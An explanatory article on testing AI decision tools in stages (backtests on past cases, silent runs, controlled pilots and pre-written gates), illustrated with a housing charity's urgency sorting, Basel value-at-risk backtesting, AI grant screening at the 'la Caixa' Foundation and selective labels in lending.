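# Staged validation of AI decision tools: tests on past cases, silent runs and controlled pilots

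## What staged validation is and where it comes from

Staged validation is the practice of testing an AI decision tool in steps before an organisation relies on it. A decision tool is an AI system whose output sorts, scores or recommends an action on individual cases. It might help decide which patient to treat first, which application to fund or which helpline message is urgent. The organisation first tests the tool on past cases, where a mistake hurts nobody. It then runs the tool on live cases but hides the output from staff. Finally, it lets some staff act on the output while others work without it. Between steps, the organisation checks the results against a criterion it wrote down beforehand.

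Staged validation uses several tests because the organisation needs to find out three separate things: whether the tool reproduces the decisions staff made in the past, whether it avoids dangerous errors (those whose harm is severe or cannot be undone), and what changes when people act on its output. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a tool that matches staff decisions in nearly every case can still make dangerous errors in the remaining few.

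A tool can also work as designed and change nothing, a failure that accuracy figures would not reveal. At Duke University's health system, the heads of an intensive care unit asked for a tool to identify heart attack patients at low risk, who could safely go elsewhere. *Accelerating health system innovation* (Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues, 2023) reports that emergency physicians overwhelmingly ignored it. They had to enter data by hand for another department's benefit, and they saw no need for software that told them how to do their own work.

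### A housing charity with 60 urgent requests

An imaginary housing charity has ten caseworkers and receives 1,200 requests for help a year, 60 of them urgent. That is about 100 requests a month, five of them urgent. An urgent request might come from a family that bailiffs will evict tomorrow, and an ordinary one from a tenant who wants advice on a rent form. The charity wants a tool that sorts incoming requests so that caseworkers read the urgent ones first. The dangerous error is for the tool to leave an urgent request in the ordinary queue.

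Suppose the charity runs a tool on last year's requests and compares its output with what staff decided. The tool misses 30 urgent requests and wrongly flags 30 others.

| | Staff: urgent | Staff: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: urgent | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Tool: not urgent | 30 | 1,110 | 1,140 |
| Total | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the tool's output matches the human decision. Here it is 1,140 out of 1,200, or 95%. A tool that never marks anything urgent would also agree with staff on 1,140 requests. Both rates are high because most requests are not urgent and both tools match the staff decision on most of those.

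The two tools differ in recall, the share of urgent requests that a tool flags. Recall is 30 out of 60, or 50%, for the tool in the table and zero for the tool that never flags. The miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are urgent, and for the tool in the table it is also 50%.

Choosing by agreement rate can even lead a charity to pick the worse tool. A second tool might find 57 of the 60 urgent requests and wrongly flag 117 others. Its agreement rate would be 90% and its precision 33%, both lower than the first tool's, but it would miss three urgent requests a year where the first misses 30. The ten caseworkers would have 174 flags to read a year, or between three and four a week, which they could surely manage.

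Many tools give each request a score, and the organisation chooses the cut-off above which a request counts as urgent. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen urgent request above a randomly chosen non-urgent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering. The charity cannot work out from a high AUC alone how many urgent requests it will miss at the cut-off it uses.

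All these figures are based on a limited number of cases and would differ in another year. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would contain the true value 95% of the time. The interval for the charity's recall of 50% is wide, from roughly 38% to 62%, because the estimate is based on only 60 urgent requests. The interval for the agreement rate, which is based on all 1,200 requests, runs from about 94% to 96%. The charity therefore has a far more precise estimate of agreement than of recall, although agreement is the less useful measure. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, ask researchers to report performance measures with such intervals, and the advice applies well beyond orthopaedics.

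### The stages and the gates between them

The usual sequence has four stages.

| Stage | What the organisation does | What it can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Runs the tool on a replay set: past cases, holding only the information available when staff decided each one | How often the tool matches past decisions; a first count of dangerous errors | Whether live data arrive complete and on time; what staff would do with the output |
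| Silent run | Runs the tool on live cases and hides the output from those who decide | Whether the results hold on current cases; more dangerous errors; how many cases the tool flags each week | What staff would do with the output |
| Controlled pilot | Gives the tool to some staff, sites or cases and keeps a comparison group without it | What changes when people act on the output | The rate of very rare errors, because pilots are small |
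| Wider use | Extends the tool to everyone and keeps counting | Rare errors; changes over time | What would have happened without the tool, once no comparison group remains |

The stages come in this order partly because nobody's case depends on the tool until the pilot, and partly because some parts of the system are only added at later stages. SALIENT, a framework for hospitals that van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023) derived in *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI*, illustrates the second reason. After a stage of defining the problem, a retrospective study tests the AI model alone on a static dataset. The silent study adds the data pipeline, which must deliver live or nearly live records. Developers don't add the screen that clinicians look at, or the working routine around it, until the pilot, so a fault in either cannot show up earlier.

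*From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts a staged framework for new surgical techniques to AI, notes that developers may train an algorithm on millions of past observations and still have no evidence from live clinical use. Similarly, if a vendor offers the charity a tool tested on two million past housing requests, that test is a large backtest and provides no evidence from live use.

A silent run mostly adds practical checks. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, lists data availability, timing, the volume of alerts and calibration (whether about 20 of every 100 cases the tool rates at 20% risk turn out to have the problem). For the later study of impact, the review recommends including a concurrent comparison group and measuring patient outcomes, safety events and resource use, "rather than only agreement with historical decisions".

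A backtest gives a first count of dangerous errors, provided that the record is accurate and contains enough of the relevant cases, and each later stage adds to that count. The rarer the error, the more cases an organisation needs, and the number grows quickly. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of tools that label anatomy during gallbladder surgery, describes an extreme case, major bile duct injury, which is so rare that proving a benefit will probably take comparisons across several hospitals and long surveillance afterwards.

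A gate separates each stage from the next. It is a criterion, written in advance, that the tool must meet before the next stage begins. It is written in advance because, by the time results arrive, the organisation has spent money and someone's reputation is attached to the project, so almost any result can look good enough to the people involved. A gate applies to a frozen version of the tool, meaning a fixed combination of model, prompt, settings and data sources. If the vendor swaps the model after the backtest, the charity's backtest results are for a different tool.

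In the gallbladder review, the evidence needed to pass a gate must be stronger the closer the output comes to an irreversible surgical action. The charity could apply the same rule. If caseworkers will read the whole queue by evening, a tool that reorders it needs less evidence than one that closes requests on its own.

### Drug trials and software releases

The idea that a product should be used more widely only as it passes each phase of testing came from medicine. The history of clinical trials published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, includes a recollection by William Goodrich, for years its chief counsel, of how drugs were tested earlier. Company physicians gave samples to doctors and collected letters in return, along the lines of "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." In 1948 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill published a trial of streptomycin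 against tuberculosis that assigned patients to treatment at random, a method partly justified by the shortage of the drug, but US law still did not require controlled trials. Congress changed the law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. The manufacturer's American partner had given samples to thousands of doctors, many of whose patients never learned that the drug was experimental. The drug amendments of 1962 required evidence of efficacy from well-controlled studies, and regulations in 1963 defined the phases of testing more clearly.

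FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes those phases as they work today. Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people, mainly to learn about dose and side effects. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and adds safety data, but is too small to show whether the drug helps. Phase 3 tests for benefit in 300 to 3,000 participants, and Phase 4 follows several thousand after approval. About 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25 to 30% from Phase 3, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get past Phase 3. If a staged process never stops anything, there is reason to doubt its tests.

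Several groups have adapted the phases of drug trials to AI. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, set out study designs for each phase, and You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment*, propose four phases named safety, efficacy, effectiveness and monitoring. Developers mostly haven't put these phases into practice. The law requires drug makers to go through them, whereas most medical AI reaches the US market on the basis of "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three of those had trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness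 or readmission to hospital.

Software engineers arrived at similar stages because they cannot reproduce real traffic in a laboratory. Before Facebook opened its chat service to some 70 million users, its pages connected to the chat servers, looked up who was online and simulated sending messages, without showing any of this on the screen. Facebook called this a "dark launch", as reported by InfoQ (2008), a news site for programmers. It closely resembles a silent run, although Facebook was testing whether its servers could handle the load, while a charity tests whether the sorting is right. No regulations like those for drugs govern silent runs, which may be why *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, still finds the practice "methodologically variable and not yet standardised".

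The controlled pilot also has a counterpart in software. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying, named after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas, as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. Engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version and compare it with the rest, the control. If the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%, and the engineers roll the change back. The charity can copy the small share and the control group, but not always the rollback, because a family that has lost its home does not get it back when the tool is switched off.

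### A gate with numbers: the Basel scheme

Banking contributed the backtest, which compares a model's forecasts with actual results, and an unusually explicit gate. Banks that trade in financial markets estimate each day how much they could lose by the next, a figure called value-at-risk. At a confidence level of 99%, the actual loss should exceed the estimate on one trading day in a hundred. The estimates feed into the capital that a bank must hold, so a model that understates risk leaves the bank with too little capital to absorb losses. Many banks were already backtesting their models when the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, made it a rule.

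Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counts the days on which its loss was larger than forecast over the most recent 250 trading days, roughly a year. An accurate model should produce two or three of these exceptions.

- Green zone, zero to four exceptions: the result alone gives no reason for concern.
- Yellow zone, five to nine: the supervisor presumes that the bank must hold more capital, by an amount that grows with the count, unless the bank can show that its model is sound.
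- Red zone, ten or more: the multiplier in the capital formula rises automatically from three to four, and the supervisor investigates.

The Committee chose three zones, although pass or fail would be simpler, because it calculated how often a single cut-off would give the wrong result and found none that worked. The table compares an accurate model with one whose forecasts cover only 97% of days.

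| Reject the model at | Chance of rejecting an accurate model | Chance of accepting the 97% model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more exceptions | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more exceptions | under 0.1% | 77.9% |

If trading results follow a normal distribution, a model with 97% coverage instead of 99% gives loss estimates that are about a fifth too low. With 250 days of data, no cut-off keeps the risks of rejecting an accurate model and accepting an inaccurate one both low. The Basel Committee therefore reserved the automatic penalty for results that an accurate model would almost never produce. For intermediate results, it put the burden of proof on the bank. It later included the scheme in its consolidated rulebook, in *MAR99 Application guidance*.

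The charity would have the same problem. Suppose it sets its gate at a recall of 90%, which allows six missed requests out of 60. By the same binomial arithmetic, a tool whose true recall is exactly 90% would fail 39% of the time by chance, while a tool whose true recall is 80% would pass 3% of the time. If the charity allows nine misses, the better tool fails only 7% of the time, but the worse one passes 21% of the time. A middle zone makes sense here too. The tool goes forward if it misses six requests or fewer and stops if it misses ten or more. If it misses seven to nine, the caseworkers read every missed request before anyone decides.

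Reading the missed requests matters because the arithmetic treats each miss as independent of the others. The Committee made the same assumption, but acknowledged that one market upheaval can cause a run of exceptions. If seven of the charity's eight missed requests came from people writing in a second language, the charity would have found one fault, and would know to keep such requests away from the tool until someone had fixed that fault.

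## Testing the tool against past decisions

A backtest is easy to get wrong because the people who build it already know how every case ended, and they tend to let that knowledge into the case files. Most of the work therefore goes into preparing the replay set, the past cases on which the tool is run.

### Building the replay set

The charity first has to choose which record the tool should match. For one request, it may have a volunteer's sorting from the morning, a caseworker's correction from the afternoon, and a note written a month later on what happened to the family. A tool that orders the morning queue should match the corrected sorting, unless the caseworker made the correction after learning new facts in a phone call. Predicting the outcome would be a different task, and for many requests the charity never learned the outcome.

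The council also has to choose a period in which the rules stayed the same. If it redefined homelessness in March, staff sorted January's requests under the old definition, and a tool that follows the new one will look wrong on them. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, ran into this problem. It built an AI screening tool for its health research programme but could not build one for its innovation programme. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* that the innovation programme had too few past proposals, and that both their structure and the criteria for judging them varied too much.

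Next, the charity has to rebuild each file as it stood on the day the request arrived. A request may have arrived as four lines on a web form, but the record exported a year later also holds a caseworker's summary, a solicitor's letter, the tag "eviction" and a new address at a hostel. Only the four lines belong in the replay set. If the case system keeps an edit history, the charity can filter by time. If it doesn't, someone has to go through the fields and delete every one whose date is uncertain. It is easy to overlook details that reveal the original decision, such as the name of a caseworker who handles all the emergencies or a file number from a series that staff use only for urgent cases.

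The charity then divides the cases by date. It uses the older ones for tuning, which covers writing the prompt, choosing examples and setting the cut-off, and scores the tool once on the newer ones. A random division would be worse because a family that wrote twice in one week could have one request on each side, and the charity would then be scoring the tool on a near copy of a case used for tuning. A division by date also resembles real use, where every case is newer than the ones used for tuning. With two years of records, the charity could tune on the 60 urgent requests from the first year and score on the 60 from the second. If it uses the second year's results to improve the prompt, those cases become tuning data too, and it needs new cases to score the tool again.

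The score is valid only for a fixed version of the tool. If the charity uses a language model over the internet, it should record the exact model version, because the supplier may change the model without changing the product name.

Language models can also give different answers to the same request on different runs, so one pass through the newer cases is not enough to show whether the tool misses the same requests every time. Suppose the charity runs the tool five times and it misses six of the 60 urgent requests each time. If it misses the same six, more runs won't help. If it misses a different six each time, the charity could flag every request that any of the five runs flags, which would catch nearly all the urgent ones but also cause more false alarms.

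### Leakage and what a language model remembers

Leakage is information in the test that the tool would not have when used, and it inflates the score. The solicitor's letter in the exported file is the ordinary kind, and careful editing removes it. With a language model, leakage can also come from the training data, which may include information about events after the decision. Editing the files cannot remove this kind. For example, if a model trained in 2025 is tested on a research proposal from 2019, its training data may include the papers that the project went on to produce.

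In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked language models for past values of economic indicators and stock prices. The models could often recall exact figures from the period their training data covered, so a backtest over that period cannot separate forecasting from memory. They also found that instructing a model to use only what was known at a given date did not stop it from drawing on later knowledge. Removing names from a text gave little protection either, since the models could often identify the company from a few clues.

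The risk that the model has already seen a case in its training data depends on how public the case was. Private housing requests are unlikely to be in the data, apart from the occasional one reported in a newspaper. Grants, court rulings and public contracts are more likely to be there, because the decision and its consequences are often online. The safest remedy is to score the tool only on cases that staff decided after the model's training data end, but this makes the replay set smaller. If the data end in January and the charity runs its test in December, it has about ten months of usable requests, including some 50 urgent ones. A simpler check is to give the model only the titles of past cases and ask how they ended. If its answers are more accurate than guesses would be, the cases were probably in its training data.

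A tool that can search the internet may find the outcomes of past cases even if its model was not trained on them. *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system of AI agents that write literature reviews on each proposal and rank the proposals through over a thousand head-to-head comparisons. Stanford Impact Labs, a funder that receives a little over 70 applications a year, tested the system on more than 200 applications from four years. An agent researching a four-year-old proposal could find the project's results or the announcement of its award. The funder does not mention limiting the search to earlier dates. It also ran the system alongside its 2025–2026 funding round, which avoids the problem because it had not yet made the awards.

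### How much agreement to expect

The charity's first tool agreed with staff on 95% of requests, and so did a tool that never flagged anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two deciders would agree if each marked its usual share of requests urgent but picked them at random. Staff and the tool each mark 5% of requests urgent. By chance, they would both choose "urgent" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of requests and both choose "not urgent" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, a total of 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47, which means the tool's agreement with staff is a little under halfway from chance to perfect. The tool that never flags gets a kappa of zero because it agrees with staff no more often than chance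 would predict.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it counts a missed eviction and a needless flag as equally bad. The charity's alternative tool missed only three urgent requests and wrongly flagged 117, but its kappa of 0.45 is lower than that of the tool that missed 30. The charity therefore still has to use recall to choose between them.

The tool's kappa should be compared with the kappa between human deciders, because no value is good in itself. A tool with a kappa of 0.47 agrees with staff about as well as they agree with each other if two caseworkers sorting the same requests separately reach 0.5, but much less well if they reach 0.85. The charity can measure agreement between staff by having two caseworkers sort a few hundred old requests without conferring. It should then calculate the tool's kappa on the same requests, because kappa shifts with the share of urgent cases in the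 sample.

Human agreement can be low in decisions about research funding. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) compared the scores of six language models with those of the original reviewers and panel members for 2,267 applications to two British research councils. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the applications in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

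| | Between two humans | Between the best model and one human |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Panel members | 0.38 | 0.14 |

At the review stage, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with a reviewer's, close to the 0.24 between two expert reviewers. The gap was much wider at the panel stage, so the study suggests that such scores might replace one reviewer or identify the weakest proposals, but not replace the panel.

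A fair comparison measures the model and the human reviewers against the same target. The same model's correlation with the average of the reviewers' scores was 0.26, but a vendor could not fairly cite this against the human figure of 0.24 as evidence that the model beats human reviewers. An average is less noisy than a single opinion, so scores tend to correlate better with it. All six models were also small ones that anyone can download, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the human figures will probably stay useful for longer than the model's.

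Reviewers agree more in other settings. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström, 2026) used applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The best model's correlation with the experts was 0.33, about 56% of the correlation between reviewers, which must therefore have been close to 0.6. Because agreement varies between settings, an organisation has to measure it among its own reviewers to set a benchmark.

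Stanford Impact Labs applied the same idea to a sequence of decisions. It first measured how well the rankings of the generalist reviewers who draw up its shortlist matched its final awards. It then tested whether the AI ranking could match the awards equally well. It reports that the AI did, at a cost of about $200 against $3,000 for the usual process, but it published no figure for either match. The comparison favored the human reviewers, because a proposal they left off the shortlist could not win, so the AI's result is somewhat better than it appears.

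### The best of twenty prompts

Writing a new prompt takes minutes, and the charity may well try 20 of them. Suppose all 20 have a true recall of 80% and make their errors independently. On 60 urgent requests, each should miss 12 on average, but by binomial arithmetic the luckiest will miss only six or seven, for a recall of about 89%. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes a gate of 90% is 47%, compared with 3% for a single prompt of this quality. If the charity chose the prompt with the best score, it would expect to miss six or seven urgent requests a year but would actually miss 12 on average.

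Twenty prompts for the same model will share many of their errors, which makes the inflation smaller than this, but it disappears only if they all fail on exactly the same cases. In the Swedish fellowship study, for example, the average correlation between the models and the experts was 0.22. The 0.33 came from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, on its best input, which was titles and summaries without the main text. Some of its lead is probably real, since it also came first on the British applications.

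Investors have long faced this problem, because a trader can try hundreds of rules on the same past prices. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 trading strategies that users of Quantopian, an online platform, had developed and backtested. For each strategy, they had at least six months of later market data that its author had not seen. A strategy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the ratio afterwards, so it barely predicted later results. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the larger the gap between its backtested and later performance.

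A sorting tool's test results should hold up better than a trading strategy's. Market prices are mostly noise, and a profitable pattern tends to disappear once others trade on it, whereas eviction notices change little from year to year. But selection works the same way in a charity: the more versions it tries before picking the best, the more that version's score tends to overstate how well it will do on new cases. The remedy is to compare the 20 prompts on the older cases, test only the winner on the newer ones, and record how many versions were tried before it. A vendor that reports a recall of 90% should be able to say how many versions it tried on those cases.

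### 959 proposals in India

In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) backtested two tools on 959 proposals that a committee had already screened for a funding programme of India's Department of Science and Technology. The committee had sent 323 to peer review and rejected 636. The researchers ran the tools on the proposal texts, mainly on the statement of objectives.

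One tool was a language model, prompted to answer yes or no to whether the objectives fitted the themes of the call. Fixed rules also excluded any proposal containing certain phrases outside the call's scope. The other tool, which was much simpler, classified each proposal by whether it matched lists of keywords. Experts drew up these lists to reflect the programme's priority of policy research over technology. The paper names this method after TF-IDF, a standard way of weighting words by how distinctive they are, but the keyword matches determined the classification. The table adds a tool that rejects everything, for comparison, and kappa values calculated from the published counts.

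| | Language model | Keyword method | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the committee | 71.7% | 80.9% | 66.3% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Selected proposals found, of 323 | 148 | 255 | 0 |
| Selected proposals missed | 175 | 68 | 323 |
| Rejected proposals passed on | 96 | 115 | 0 |

The model agreed with the committee 71.7% of the time, only about five percentage points more often than a tool that rejects everything. It missed 54% of the proposals that the committee wanted reviewed. Nagarajappa and colleagues give more weight to these missed proposals, because peer reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that passes screening but never see one that screening has removed.

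The model forwarded fewer proposals than the keyword method, 244 against 370, but this strictness doesn't fully explain the gap in their results, so a more generous prompt might not have closed it. A stricter tool should be right more often about the proposals it forwards, yet 61% of the model's choices matched the committee's, against 69% for the keyword method.

A funder can learn less from the result about language models in general, because the study tested a single set-up and the paper does not name the model. Some of the 175 misses may be due to the exclusion rules, which could reject a proposal regardless of the model's output, and the paper doesn't separate the two causes. The keyword method may also have had an advantage, because the paper describes no held-out test. If the experts refined their keyword lists using these 959 decisions, the method's 79% recall was measured on the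 same data used to tune it and would fall on new proposals. The paper also doesn't measure how often two committees would have agreed. The committee decided only which proposals went on to peer review, so the 323 are proposals it considered worth reviewing, not proposals that won funding, although the paper sometimes calls them fundable.

The methods disagreed on 314 proposals, including 94 that the model picked and the keyword method rejected. A funder could forward every proposal that either method picks, which here would have meant 464 proposals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the keyword method's 68 misses were among the 94. The paper does not report this number, and anyone repeating the study should count it.

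### From backtest to live screening at the "la Caixa" Foundation

CRANE, a research network supported by the national funder UK Research and Innovation, was quick to use AI "triage" and rejected half the proposals in a cybersecurity call with it. In autumn 2026, after a backlash from academics, it promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

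The "la Caixa" Foundation's health programme receives several hundred proposals a year and funds around one in twenty. Peer reviewers complained that many proposals were immature, and the foundation wanted a tool to find those before review. It first checked its past evaluations for bias by gender and geography and found no systematic bias. It then trained three language models on the full text of earlier proposals and their reviewers' scores. The models were specialised in biomedical text and much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. Each model sorts a proposal into a top, middle or bottom class. For the 2023 call, the bottom class meant a score below 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 8. The tool flags a proposal for removal only if all three models put it in the bottom class.

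The backtest checked how well the models identified the lowest-scoring proposals from earlier calls. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues published no accuracy figures for it, so readers can't see how well the backtest predicted later results.

In 2022 the foundation ran the tool on live proposals while the normal process went ahead without it. The tool flagged 116 of 546 proposals. Two experienced evaluators read each flagged proposal and were told to reinstate it if either had a reasonable doubt. They reinstated 30, so the other 86 would have been removed. After the call closed, the foundation compared these decisions with the real results. None of the 30 reinstated proposals had reached the interview stage, but one of the other 86 had won a grant.

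One lost grant among 86 removals is encouraging but weak evidence. At the programme's usual success rate, removing 86 proposals at random would have removed about four winners on average, and one or none about 6% of the time. The foundation had also slipped 13 unflagged proposals into the evaluators' pile. Both evaluators wanted to discard one of these, which had also won a grant. The human check had the same weakness as the tool, at least in these two cases, since both projects looked very different from those that usually succeed in the programme.

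The tool went live in 2023. CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call*, the foundation's own record, confirms the numbers for that year, and its pages for the 2024, 2025 and 2026 calls continue the series. A dash marks a figure missing from the foundation's pages.

| Call | Proposals | Flagged | Reinstated | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (output hidden) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
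| 2024 | 580 | – | – | 41 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 (press report) | 46 (press report) | 76 |
| 2026 | 800 | – | – | 78 |

Two of the 2025 figures, the 122 proposals the tool flagged and the 46 the evaluators reinstated, come from a news story, *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The foundation's page confirms the 714 proposals, the 76 removals, the 638 that went to peer review and the 34 that won grants. It doesn't include the two press figures, but they are consistent with the 76 removals, since 122 less 46 is 76.

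Where the number of flags is known, the evaluators reversed between a quarter and nearly two fifths of them. They were clearly judging the proposals themselves rather than simply accepting the tool's choices. A funder that automatically rejected every flagged proposal would have lost many that its own experts wanted to keep. Of the 35 proposals the evaluators reinstated in 2023, one reached the interview stage and none won a grant.

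The tool saves reviewers a modest amount of work. Every proposal in peer review gets at least three full reviews, so removing 76 proposals in 2025 spared reviewers at least 228 full reviews, but it required 244 quicker readings of flagged proposals by evaluators. After the 2022 trial, some evaluators doubted that this was worth the effort and suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening. The foundation answered that a quick reading for reasonable doubt takes far less effort than a full review, and that a lottery would still include too many immature proposals.

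Live use also prevented the comparison that had been informative in 2022. The 63 proposals removed in 2023 never got a peer-review score, so nobody can say whether any of them would have won. The only hint comes from similar proposals, which one or two of the three models had put in the bottom class. These still went to peer review that year, and only one reached the interviews. It did not win.

The foundation planned to retrain the models every year, counting proposals that the screening had removed as examples of the bottom class. The tool would then learn partly from its own earlier flags. The hidden run of 2022 also did not test the retrained models. A funder could send a few randomly chosen flagged proposals to peer review each year to see how reviewers rate proposals that each new version would have removed.

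Applicants have little chance to expose a mistake. In 2024, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues called the lack of an appeal their major concern. The "la Caixa" Foundation's 2026 evaluation guidelines still exclude any appeal against a rejection at this stage. In *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025) announced plans to explain the tool's flags and give the public access to the tool, which would at least let applicants test a draft.

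### When agreement copies past bias

The tests described so far use past decisions as the standard to match. Critics of AI in peer review object to this because a tool may agree with reviewers only because it reproduces their prejudices. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues give the example of readability. If reviewers used to mark down proposals by people who don't write English as a first language, a tool that measures polish will match the reviewers well and keep marking those people down. The charity has the same problem if its staff were slower to see the urgency in badly spelled requests, because a tool tuned on their decisions would score higher for repeating the mistake.

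In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed that reviewers at the Swedish Medical Research Council had rated women applying for fellowships as less competent than equally productive men. A model that agreed perfectly with those reviewers would have reproduced the gap in ratings.

Counting results by group is a partial safeguard, and the "la Caixa" pages give enough data to do this for gender. Over the four live calls, 10.3% of the proposals led by women and 10.0% of those led by men dropped out before peer review, nearly all of them after an AI flag. The rate was higher for men in 2023 and 2024 and for women in 2025 and 2026, but differences of this size could easily be chance. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the counts can't show whether the removed proposals were equally weak in both groups, and they don't measure the tool's known tendency to flag unusual projects.

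An organisation can use a backtest to check its staff's past decisions as well as the tool's, because the test produces a short list of cases on which the two differ. No other method finds doubtful past decisions with so little work. The charity's first tool differed from staff on 60 of 1,200 requests. Two caseworkers could re-read those 60, mixed with 60 on which tool and staff had agreed, without seeing either decision. Hiding the decisions matters because the "la Caixa" evaluators said that knowing an algorithm had flagged a proposal might sway them. Suppose the caseworkers conclude that eight of the 30 requests that only the tool flagged were urgent. The charity has then found eight families whom it left waiting, and the tool's recall rises from 30 out of 60 (50%) to 38 out of 68 (56%).

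The objection is strongest, and the method weakest, when the tool and staff share a prejudice. They then agree on the affected cases, so only the 60 agreed requests in the pile might reveal it. A tool trained on past decisions will share more of the staff's habits than a general language model that works from written criteria, so its disagreements with staff are less likely to reveal those habits.

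Even a clear disagreement may be hard to interpret. Stanford Impact Labs found that its system would have shortlisted somewhat different projects from those its reviewers chose, and that the changes might affect some fields or methods more than others. It thought the AI may have identified merit that its reviewers missed, but acknowledged that it could not yet tell whether the changes were an improvement or a new bias. People still review every proposal.

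## When the record of past decisions does not contain the right answer

An organisation can avoid copying its staff's habits by testing the tool against what happened after each decision instead of against the decision itself. But the decision often determines whether anyone learns what would have happened. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. The record therefore contains outcomes only for cases that past decision-makers treated in a certain way, a problem researchers call selective labels.

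### What a lender never learns

Suppose 1,000 people applied to a lender last year. Staff accepted 600 of them, and 60 of those defaulted, a rate of 10%. The lender runs a tool on the same applications and finds that the tool would have accepted 650.

| | Staff accepted | Staff refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tool would accept | 500 (40 defaults) | 150 (outcome unknown) |
| Tool would refuse | 100 (20 defaults) | 250 (outcome unknown) |

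The lender can check the tool's decisions where it is stricter than staff. Of the 100 applicants whom staff accepted and the tool would have refused, 20 defaulted, twice the usual rate of 10%. But nobody knows how many of the 150 applicants whom only the tool would accept would have defaulted, because they never got a loan. If all 150 had repaid, the tool's default rate would have been 40 out of 650, or 6%. If all had defaulted, it would have been 190 out of 650, or 29%. The staff's rate of 10% lies between the two, so the lender cannot tell from this backtest whether the tool would do better. A vendor could divide 40 defaults by 500 loans and advertise a rate of 8%, but that figure leaves out the 150 applicants whose outcomes are unknown.

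D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the width of the range depends on the share of cases that people refused and the tool would accept. Here that share is 150 out of 650, or the 23 percentage points between 6% and 29%. There would be no gap if the tool only turned down applicants whom staff had already accepted, because the record shows whether those applicants repaid. The lender could therefore begin by using the tool as a second check on acceptances. In the past cases, this would have cut defaults from 60 to 40, but the lender would also have refused 80 people who repaid.

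The same gap appears in medicine whenever doctors test only some patients. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes models that look for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common. Only an echocardiogram, which is about 20 times as expensive, can confirm the disease, so the right answer is known only for patients whose doctor ordered one. The model would be most useful for everyone else, but the disease occurs at a different rate among them than in the test data, so a hospital can't assume that the same share of alarms will be correct.

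### Bounds and lenient deciders

The range from 6% to 29% involves no assumptions about the 150 refused applicants, and few lenders would believe either end of it. An analyst can narrow it by assuming a limit on how much worse the refused applicants were than the 500 whom both staff and tool would accept, 8% of whom defaulted. If the 150 would have defaulted at between one and two times that rate, they would have added 12 to 24 defaults, and the tool's overall default rate would be between 8.0% and 9.8%, below the old 10%. If the limit is three times, the upper end rises to 11.7% and the tool may be worse.

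The conclusion changes when the refused applicants default at just over twice the rate of the accepted ones. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) call this point the breakdown level in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. They studied loan applications to a large Australian bank, where a credit score looked more accurate for people with higher incomes, and calculated how much the unseen cases would have to differ from the observed ones for that gap to disappear. Someone still has to judge whether a difference that large is plausible, which for the lender means asking its staff how they chose whom to refuse.

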